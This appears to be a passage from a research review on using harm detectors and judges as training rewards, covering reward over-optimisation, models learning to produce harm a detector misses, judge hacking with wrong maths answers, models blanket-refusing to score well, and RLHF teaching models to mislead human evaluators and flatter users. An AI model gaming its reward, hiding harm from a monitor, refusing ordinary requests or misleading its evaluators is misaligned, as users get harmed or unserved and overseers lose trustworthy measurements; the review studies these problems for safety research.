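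Suppose the helpfulness reward multiplies the odds of a missed harmful reply against a safe one by five, and the penalty for a flag is large enough to eliminate flagged replies. The odds rise from 2:90 to 10:90. The true harm rate is then 10%, the same as before training, but the detector flags nothing.

At β = 0.25, a bonus of only 0.4 over a safe reply is enough for missed harm, because it multiplies the odds by exp(0.4 / 0.25), or about 5. At β = 0.125, the same bonus multiplies the odds by about 25, and the true harm rate reaches 35%. More optimisation pressure never increased total harm in this example when the detector's verdict was the only reward, but it makes the model more dangerous once helpfulness favours harm the detector misses.

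The example leaves out false positives. Training also suppresses the safe replies that a real detector flags, so the reported harm rate falls partly because false alarms disappear.

The formula also leaves out generalisation. It treats each prompt separately and lets each reply's probability change freely, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Sharing parameters can help if a model that learns to decline one weapon request also declines others, including some whose answers the detector would have missed. It can also hurt, because when a flagged reply becomes less likely, most of the lost probability may go to similar replies. If half of the eight flagged replies turned into reworded versions that pass and the other half into safe answers, the detector would flag no harmful replies and missed harm would triple to 6% of all replies, even without any reward for helpfulness.

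### Training can reinforce only what the model produces

Under the formula, a reply that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. Nearly the same is true of very rare replies in a real training run, because the algorithm can reward a reply only after the model has produced it. If one reply in a million contains a kind of harm that the detector always misses, a run of 76,800 replies has about a 7% chance of including at least one. A detector can therefore have a serious blind spot that never comes up in training.

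Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this explains which errors a model learns to exploit. Their judges grade mathematics by deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer. Some judges accept junk, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues call an accepted junk answer a false positive, which is equivalent to a false negative for a harm detector.

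They predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure:

exposure = replies per training step × share that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run, for instance, the model first exploited a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms..."). The starting model made this claim in 2.1% of replies, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 replies per step, its exposure was 3.3 accepted replies per step. The judge accepted a vaguer claim, that theorems proved the answer correct, 90% of the time, but this claim appeared in only 0.6% of replies, for an exposure of 1.4.

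The researchers had to plant these patterns because the models rarely produced them on their own. Only 19 of 174,760 replies from their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 families of junk they studied, and unmodified models learned no exploit within 300 training steps. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by junk. Across three versions, each family made up 0.3% of the examples in one, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third. This let the researchers separate how often the model produced a pattern from how readily the judge accepted it. The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges.

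An exploit took hold in 12 of the runs. The first pattern to do so had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 accepted replies per step took hold in these runs. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and all six were correct.

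A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

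Exploits took hold only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each reply with the model's other replies to the same prompt. When most of them fail, a junk reply that gets accepted stands out and receives a large boost, about 2.6 times the boost on easy problems. If the same holds for harm detectors, a missed harmful reply would get the largest boost on prompts where the detector flags nearly everything else. But a refusal that passes on the same prompt would get the same boost, so the outcome would depend on which of the two the model produces more often.

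Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took hold later, sometimes despite low initial exposure. When a rule blocked the winning pattern, another took hold after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. These results come from one small model, with known patterns and artificial seeding. They support auditing the model and the detector together before training, but they don't show that a safety team could list the relevant kinds of harm in advance.

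### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the point at which replies stop improving, or get worse, as the reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looking for a regular relationship between optimisation pressure and quality. They studied reward models, which score replies by how much people would probably like them, in general instruction-following tasks.

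Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and watched the gold score. Their measure of distance from the starting model was d = √KL. For best-of-n selection, which samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they found:

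gold score = d × (α − γd)

For reinforcement learning they found:

gold score = d × (α − γ log d)

The gold score starts at zero. α describes the early gains and γ describes how quickly they run out. Both constants can depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. (Gao and colleagues write γ as β, which is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing.

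The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. Since the KL of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that peak means choosing among about 150 replies. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they checked it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

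Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. If the proxy is the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, some of the selection is wasted on that noise, but the gold score still rises. They attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to replies that move outside the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. For a harm detector, this is distribution shift caused by training the model against it.

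Later researchers have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the setup with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five reward models on the same data and either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. Either rule eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small KL penalty, while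 a single reward model needed one 20 times larger and gave worse results. But the rules can help only when at least one of the five models gives a bad reply a low score, and the harm detectors described earlier often make the same mistakes as one another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to:

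√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the largest KL that the developer allows. Pressure beyond about log M is wasted or harmful, because the data contain too little information to guide it. Adding labels also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, increases √log M by only 40%. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this form fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. But for their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well.

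*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge creative writing, and again found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to the quality of the writing model it produced. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

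None of these laws was fitted to harm detectors, and a KL limit that preserves general quality may do little to preserve recall. In the three-group example, removing every flagged reply requires a KL of only 0.08, because those replies were 8% of the total. The escape outcome, with true harm back at 10%, requires 0.16. Both values are below the KL of choosing the better of two replies, which is 0.19 by Gao and colleagues' formula. When harm is rare, a model can therefore change which kinds of harm it produces while staying very close to the original model.

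### Four routes to a better score

A falling reported harm rate can come from very different changes in the replies. Suppose a model gives 90 useful harmless replies in every 100, of which the detector wrongly flags two, and ten harmful ones, of which it catches eight. The table shows what happens if training takes each route to its end:

| Change in the replies | Reported harm rate | True harm rate | Useful harmless replies per 100 |
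|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Fewer harmful replies | 2% | 2% | 98 |
| Blanket refusal | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Harmless surface changes | 8% | 10% | 90 |
| Harm in forms the detector misses | 2% | 10% | 90 |

The developers want fewer harmful replies. Here the model replaces the eight flagged replies with useful safe ones, and the remaining reports are false alarms.

A model that refuses every request gets the best score from the detector, and the Qwen team's model came close to doing this when Qwen3Guard's verdict was its only reward. Evaluators can spot this quickly by counting refusals or measuring helpfulness on ordinary requests.

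The model makes some harmless changes to its wording that avoid false alarms. For example, it gives a wedding photographer tips on how to "photograph" a couple instead of how to "shoot" them. This improves the detector's precision but doesn't make anyone safer.

In the last route, the model keeps the harmful content but changes its form. For example, the HarmBench judge missed far more harm in the story versions that Eiras and colleagues tested. A model that already tells stories sometimes could earn more reward from that judge by telling them more often.

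A model that gives fewer harmful replies can get the same scores as one that gives harmful replies the detector misses. Both have a reported harm rate of 2%, although their true rates are 2% and 10%. People have to read replies that the detector passed to find the difference. Real training probably lowers the reported rate in several ways at once, and preventing one can encourage another. For instance, developers who add a helpfulness reward to prevent blanket refusal also add the incentive that produced escape in the earlier example.

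### Selection without training

A filter that discards flagged replies and samples again leaves the dialogue model unchanged but changes the mix of replies that users receive. In the three-group example, of every 92 replies that pass the filter, 90 are safe and 2 are harmful ones the detector missed. This is the same 2.2% harm rate that reward training approaches as β goes to zero. Grading the filtered replies with the same detector gives a measured harm rate of zero.

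Best-of-N selection has this effect with as few as two samples. If the operator draws two replies and shows one that passes the detector whenever there is one, 0.64% of the replies shown are harmful and flagged, and 2.16% are harmful and missed, so recall on the replies shown is 23%.

Choosing the reply with the lowest harm score, rather than any reply that passes the detector, can reduce or increase harm. If the harmful replies that the detector misses usually score just below the threshold, safer replies will be chosen over them. But if these missed replies, which make up 2% of all replies, always get the lowest scores, one will be chosen whenever the sample contains any. The chance of that is 18% with a sample of ten replies and 64% with fifty.

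Developers also create pressure toward evasion when they save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and release the one with the best safety score. As in the earlier comparison of an original and a newer model, a more harmful checkpoint can get the best score if the detector misses more of its harm. The more checkpoints developers compare, the more likely it is that recall is unusually low on one of them.

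*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this kind of selection is still much safer than training. In its example, which concerns whole models, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the developer trains on the test result, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, the chance may stay near 10%. This is because training can change a misaligned model so that the test no longer detects it, while discarding a failed model doesn't make the next one more likely to pass.

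The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is an intuition about how training behaves. The post concedes that developers usually use earlier scores to choose what to try next, which makes selection more like training. A comment on the post adds that training ideas may succeed or fail together, so repeated attempts could help less than the arithmetic suggests. The argument is also weaker for checkpoints from a single run that used the same detector as its reward, because they are not independent attempts and training has pushed all of them toward the harm that this detector misses.

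*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behaviour, so developers can't keep all of them out of training. They have to choose which ones to hold back, and that choice determines what they can still measure afterwards.

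## What have experiments found when a detector is used as the training reward?

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early study, used filtering and steering instead of reinforcement learning to push a language model towards low toxicity scores. People then checked whether the text had really become less toxic.

### Low toxicity scores and their cost

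The model, built at DeepMind, had 1.4 billion parameters and continued whatever text it received. The researchers tried three methods, separately and together. They removed every training document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and the strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They drew up to four continuations of each prompt and returned one with a low score from a separate toxicity classifier. They also used PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal activations during generation, to steer the model towards text that a small classifier rates as non-toxic.

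For the automatic test, the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. With all three methods combined, that share fell from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for non-toxic ones.

In the human study, at least three raters scored each of 300 continuations per setting. High scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to compensate. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, and they were generally lower in settings with lower average Perspective scores.

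After strong mitigation, however, most of the continuations that Perspective API rated as likely toxic were false positives. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Some loss of precision is unavoidable when harm becomes rarer, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but this loss meant that Welbl and colleagues couldn't tell whether lower scores would make the text less toxic or only remove more harmless text. Their sample contained relatively few low-scoring continuations, so it provides weaker evidence about toxicity that Perspective API missed.

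Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about and by marginalised groups. The researchers measured this by the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token badly. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted worse, than on tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English.

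When the researchers used these tweets as prompts, Perspective API flagged at least one of the filtered model's continuations as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. But human raters who read 100 continuations for each group found similar levels of toxicity in both.

Average loss can also hide the damage from filtering a model's output. If the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, and each text is n tokens long, the loss per token can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. With an acceptance rate of 1% and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, which is small compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4 on ordinary web text. A filter could therefore block every text that mentions a female actor and barely change the average loss.

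### A guard model and a helpfulness score

When the Qwen team trained a model with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes the team's second, hybrid reward, which adds a helpfulness score from a separate model, WorldPM. A reply that the guard labels unsafe receives −10 or less, and a refusal receives −5 or less. Any other reply receives its helpfulness score.

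The team tested the results on a set of 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Two detectors that had no part in the reward judged safety: WildGuard and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. These are the results in the mode without written-out reasoning:

| | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
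| Guard-only reward | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The hybrid reward made the model safer, according to both graders, and the model refused less often. On Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, its win rate rose from 9.5% to 10.7%. It did worse on some other measures, such as a set of difficult science questions, where its score in reasoning mode fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

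The two graders give different estimates of how much unsafe material is left. WildGuard's figures imply that the share of unsafe replies fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, a nineteenfold reduction. Qwen3-235B's imply a fall from 52.5% to 13.5%, less than a fourfold one. If every Qwen3-235B verdict were right, WildGuard's recall would have been at most 67% before training and at most 14% afterwards.

This would be concentration rather than escape. On the same assumption, WildGuard missed harm in at least 17.2% of replies before training (52.5% minus 35.3%) and in at most 13.5% afterwards, so the amount of missed harm fell even though it probably made up a larger share of the remaining harm.

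The gap could also come from a difference in policy. Refusals give graders little to disagree about, which is why both scored the guard-only model at almost 100%. The hybrid model rarely refused, so most of its replies to harmful prompts were something else, such as partial answers or general advice, which a strict grader will flag more often than a lenient one. The hybrid reward may also have been lenient. The guard-only reward treated "controversial" replies as failures, but the hybrid formula penalises only those labelled unsafe, and the technical report doesn't explain how it treats the controversial ones.

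Qwen3-235B is not a fully independent check either, because an earlier version helped label Qwen3Guard's training data and the two may share some errors. Shared errors would tend to make Qwen3-235B flag too few replies from a model trained against Qwen3Guard, which makes its 13.5% figure harder to dismiss. Settling the question would require human labels for a sample of the replies that WildGuard passed and Qwen3-235B flagged, which the technical report does not include.

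### Measuring missed harm during training

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tracked how much harm a training detector missed as training went on. Their main detector was TypeSafe's commercial product Jev, which takes a yes-or-no question about a reply and returns only a probability. They trained two dialogue models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight replies to each of 32 prompts. Of the prompts in the pool, 40% were harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary instructions.

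In the main version, a reply to a harmful prompt earned 1 minus Jev's probability that it was harmful. Replies to the other prompts earned 1 minus Jev's probability that they were refusals. The researchers also tried five variations:

- A yes-or-no reward, which gave 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- The main reward with a helpfulness score added on borderline and ordinary prompts.
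- The main reward with a second judge, GPT-4o mini, deciding the cases where Jev was uncertain.
- GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict on every reply to a harmful prompt.
- WildGuard's probability in place of Jev's.

Two other detectors served as reference judges and did not affect the reward. Qwen3Guard scored all 76,800 replies in each run, and only its "unsafe" label counted as harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored all the replies to harmful prompts and a fifth of the rest.

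The researchers counted a harmful reply as a confident miss if Jev gave it less than a 7% probability of harm. They calculated confident misses as a percentage of harmful replies (the missed share) and as a percentage of all replies to harmful prompts (the missed amount), then compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. A rising share with a falling amount counts as concentration, and a statistically significant rise in the amount counts as escape.

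In one Llama run, for example, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard judged harmful fell from 13.9% to 4.0%. The share of those harmful replies that Jev missed rose from 12.5% to 32.1%, but missed harmful replies fell from 1.74% to 1.30% of all replies. Training removed a larger proportion of the harm that Jev could detect than of the harm it missed.

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, either alone or with the helpfulness score. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the missed amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, but the missed share rose in nine. Measured with gpt-oss, the missed amount fell in ten. In three of the 11 runs, the researchers changed the optimisation pressure. The strongest pressure, a higher learning rate, cut the missed amount from 1.91% to 0.77%.

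The table gives the results of two Llama runs under each reward. The missed amounts use Qwen3Guard as the reference. Attack success is the share of 300 HarmBench requests that drew a harmful reply from the final model, according to HarmBench's judge. Attack success was 28.7% before training.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Missed amount, first run | Missed amount, second run | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
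| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness on other prompts | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Jev's verdict, yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 2.3%, 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict, yes or no | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
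| WildGuard's probability | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 4.0%, 6.3% |

### Escape under a yes-or-no reward

Jev's yes-or-no verdict met the criterion for escape in both runs. Attack success on HarmBench still fell by more than 40%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

In the idealised formula from the previous section, a reward of 1 or 0 raises missed harm only slightly, but here missed harm rose by 63% in one run and 87% in the other. Training must have increased missed harm in another way too, perhaps by turning replies that Jev flagged into similar ones that it passed.

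The probability reward can distinguish between replies that the yes-or-no reward scores the same. If Jev gives a subtly harmful reply a 6% probability of harm and a refusal 1%, the yes-or-no reward gives both a 1, but the probability reward gives the refusal slightly more. GRPO scales the differences within each group of eight replies, so even a small difference can affect training. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that on harmful prompts, 92% of the groups had eight identical rewards under the yes-or-no version, and so provided no signal, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

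The evidence against yes-or-no rewards is limited. The researchers tried Jev's yes-or-no verdict only on Llama, in two runs. Training on GPT-4o mini's verdicts also raised the missed amount on Llama, but not significantly, and on Qwen2.5 it fell. When the researchers later split the prompts by topic, the rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 percentage points in one run with Jev's verdict and 6.7 in the other. The early window contained fewer than 60 such prompts per run, and gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on them.

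A graded reward doesn't guarantee safety either. When WildGuard's probability was the reward, Qwen3Guard's measured rate of harmful replies fell below 1%, and its measure of the missed amount hardly changed. But according to gpt-oss, the missed amount rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the replies behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. If the researchers had used only Qwen3Guard as a reference, they would have found no sign of escape.

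This result is also relevant to the Qwen team's experiment, which used WildGuard as a grader. If WildGuard passes replies that refuse at first and then comply, its 98.1% could include some of them. But no one has checked the replies from the WildGuard runs by hand, so gpt-oss may have flagged some harmless ones.

### Shared misses and the human audit

Before training, the researchers tested Jev on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. It confidently rated 30 of them harmless. It never confidently flagged a harmless reply, so all of its confident errors were the kind a model can exploit. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 replies, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them. A newer version of Jev, which the researchers used for the Qwen2.5 runs, confidently rated 29 harmful replies harmless.

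Two people then labelled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. Only eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%) received a final human label of "harmful", including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard's labels had therefore overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold.

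The audit makes the missed harm look much smaller, but it covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether the amount rose or fell. It is also noisy, as the annotators' kappa was 0.21, much lower than in most of the labelling studies above, and they never both labelled the same confident miss harmful. If one "harmful" label had been enough, the figure for the 60 replies would have been 33.3%. Many of these replies were evidently borderline for people as well as for detectors.

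After weighting, an estimated 0.1% of the replies that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed were harmful. Such replies are so common that they may contain about as much missed harm as the replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. In each group, the missed harm comes to roughly one in 1,000 replies to harmful prompts, and both estimates depend on two harmful replies. A reference judge that overstates missed harm in one group of replies can therefore fail to find it in another.

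The audit found ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only the same one. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini would not have helped with these replies, because Jev was confident about them. Among the cases where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o mini caught seven of nine harmful replies but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones.

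### Attack success and refusals

Adding the helpfulness score to the reward produced the best results on Llama. Attack success fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in the other. With gpt-oss as the judge, the trained models also won 59% and 53% of comparisons with the original on ordinary instructions, while models trained without the helpfulness score won only 23% and 34%. On Qwen2.5, the same reward cut attack success from 24.0% to 2.7% and 11.7%, but the trained models were still slightly less helpful than the original.

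The training pool did not include HarmBench's requests, so the improvement carried over to new requests. However, the HarmBench judge that produced the count is itself a detector, and it missed 36% of harmful replies in story form when Eiras and colleagues tested it. Scores on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark with its own judge, also improved, from 0.018 to 0.004 and 0.006.

Refusals remained a problem on a set of difficult borderline prompts. The original Qwen2.5 model refused 17.9% of them. After training with Jev's probability alone, it refused 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. With the helpfulness score, it refused 70.2% and 26.6%. With the same score, Llama's refusals rose in one run and fell in the other.

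Results also changed a lot during training. In one Llama run with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, attack success was 73.0% after 100 steps, 1.7% after 200 and 7.7% after 300. Lee, Moon and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating several checkpoints, although choosing the one that scores best would add the selection pressure described in the previous section.

### Judges that accept wrong answers

Harm is hard to label, so researchers often study the same problem with mathematics, where they can check every answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A language model that stayed fixed during training judged each solution without access to the correct answer. The reward was its estimated probability that the solution was correct.

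The table shows results for the smaller model with six judges. The first two columns of results come from 200 test problems, and the last comes from wrong answers to other problems, sampled before and during training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
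| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none produced a more accurate model by step 150. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than four percentage points. The wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent, confident solutions that set the problem up incorrectly or contained an arithmetic error. The strongest judge accepted one in which the model correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

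Wang checked whether the training method was at fault by rewarding correct answers directly. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved under them. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the strongest judge may just mean that it couldn't learn much from so short a run. The short run doesn't explain the sharp drops under weak judges, since rewarding correct answers caused nothing similar.

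Judges with a higher AUROC before training tended to be fooled less by the end of it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would exploit it. But the two studies used different kinds of judges. Wang's were general-purpose models with no extra training, and he limits his conclusion to those. He cites work by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which more accurate verifiers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, too, the more accurate judge had been built from the less accurate one.

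A judge's size alone did not reliably predict how well it resisted exploitation. Judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers, depending on who had built them. Wang also tested whether exploitation is slower when the judge is much more capable than the model it trains. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger gap in ability instead reached a set level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy. The study includes only one judge smaller than the model it trained, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did.

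### People as the detector

Human judgment can also fail when models are trained to satisfy it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to earn human approval and then measured how well people could still recognise wrong answers. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and was scored by reward models trained on human ratings. The other wrote short programs and was rewarded if the code passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar tests.

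After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two versions of the question-answering reward and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply:

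| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer obvious mistakes, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent at least as much time on outputs from the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

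Evaluators without a time limit would probably have caught more errors, and these models are now old and small. *RLHS* (2025) found a related problem in a simulated marketplace. People were slightly more satisfied at first with a model trained on immediate feedback than with one trained on feedback that took later consequences into account. When they learned how their choices had turned out, their satisfaction with the first model fell significantly.

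OpenAI also encountered this problem with GPT-4o. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), it withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This bias is a problem for harm detection because agreement is what makes a reply harmful when a user applauds violence.

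These results limit what we can conclude from a human audit, because labellers working under time pressure may miss more harm in a model trained for human approval than in its predecessor. The Jev models were trained with a different reward, so their audit doesn't have this problem in the same form, but its results are still uncertain because the annotators often disagreed.

### Why the outcomes differed

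The Jev and Wang experiments probably had different results largely because one concerned harm and the other mathematics. A model that can already refuse can easily satisfy a harm detector by becoming safer. A small model can't improve at mathematics as easily, and even rewarding correct answers directly produced only modest gains. When real improvement is difficult, it is easier to earn reward with convincing mistakes. Wang's judges also gave graded scores, so a graded reward was not enough to prevent exploitation.

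Refusing is a poor solution when users need an answer. Developers then want the model to handle questions well, such as sensitive medical ones, and this is the harder case, closer to solving a mathematics problem correctly. That difficulty would be consistent with the rise in missed harm on health prompts under Jev's yes-or-no reward, although that result came from a small, unplanned comparison.

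The two successful helpfulness rewards also differ in which prompts they cover. The Jev experiments scored helpfulness only on borderline and ordinary prompts, so a harmful reply to a harmful prompt gained nothing by being useful. The Qwen team's formula also scored helpfulness on harmful prompts, so a detailed harmful answer that Qwen3Guard missed could receive a higher reward than a refusal. The same incentive led to escape in the previous section's invented example. Both of the team's graders still found less harm overall after training, and nobody has compared the two designs on the same model. On present evidence, the Jev design is the safer choice because it achieved low attack success without creating that incentive.

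The models in these experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the Jev runs lasted 300 steps and covered only single exchanges. A more capable model or a longer run could produce kinds of missed harm that were too rare to be reinforced here. The studies of harm also relied mostly on other detectors to count what the training detector missed. Welbl and colleagues had people rate text from the original and altered models, but they concentrated on high-scoring text. The Jev audit included replies that had passed, but only from the end of training. Having people label random samples of passed replies from before and after training would measure the change in missed harm directly.

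## Should the detector be updated together with the model or kept fixed?

In the experiments above, the detector stayed the same while the dialogue model changed. Developers can instead retrain the detector periodically on the model's newest replies, or update both continuously during training. The evidence so far favours periodic retraining with fresh human labels, as long as developers also keep the old labels. Continuous updating of both has worked in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The closest test on chatbot safety doesn't show whether updating the detector helped.

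In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a dialogue model against a detector until the detector flags none of the model's harmful replies, but 220 of every 10,000 replies are still harmful.

If the detector stays fixed, further training provides no signal for reducing those 220, and a helpfulness reward may even increase the number.

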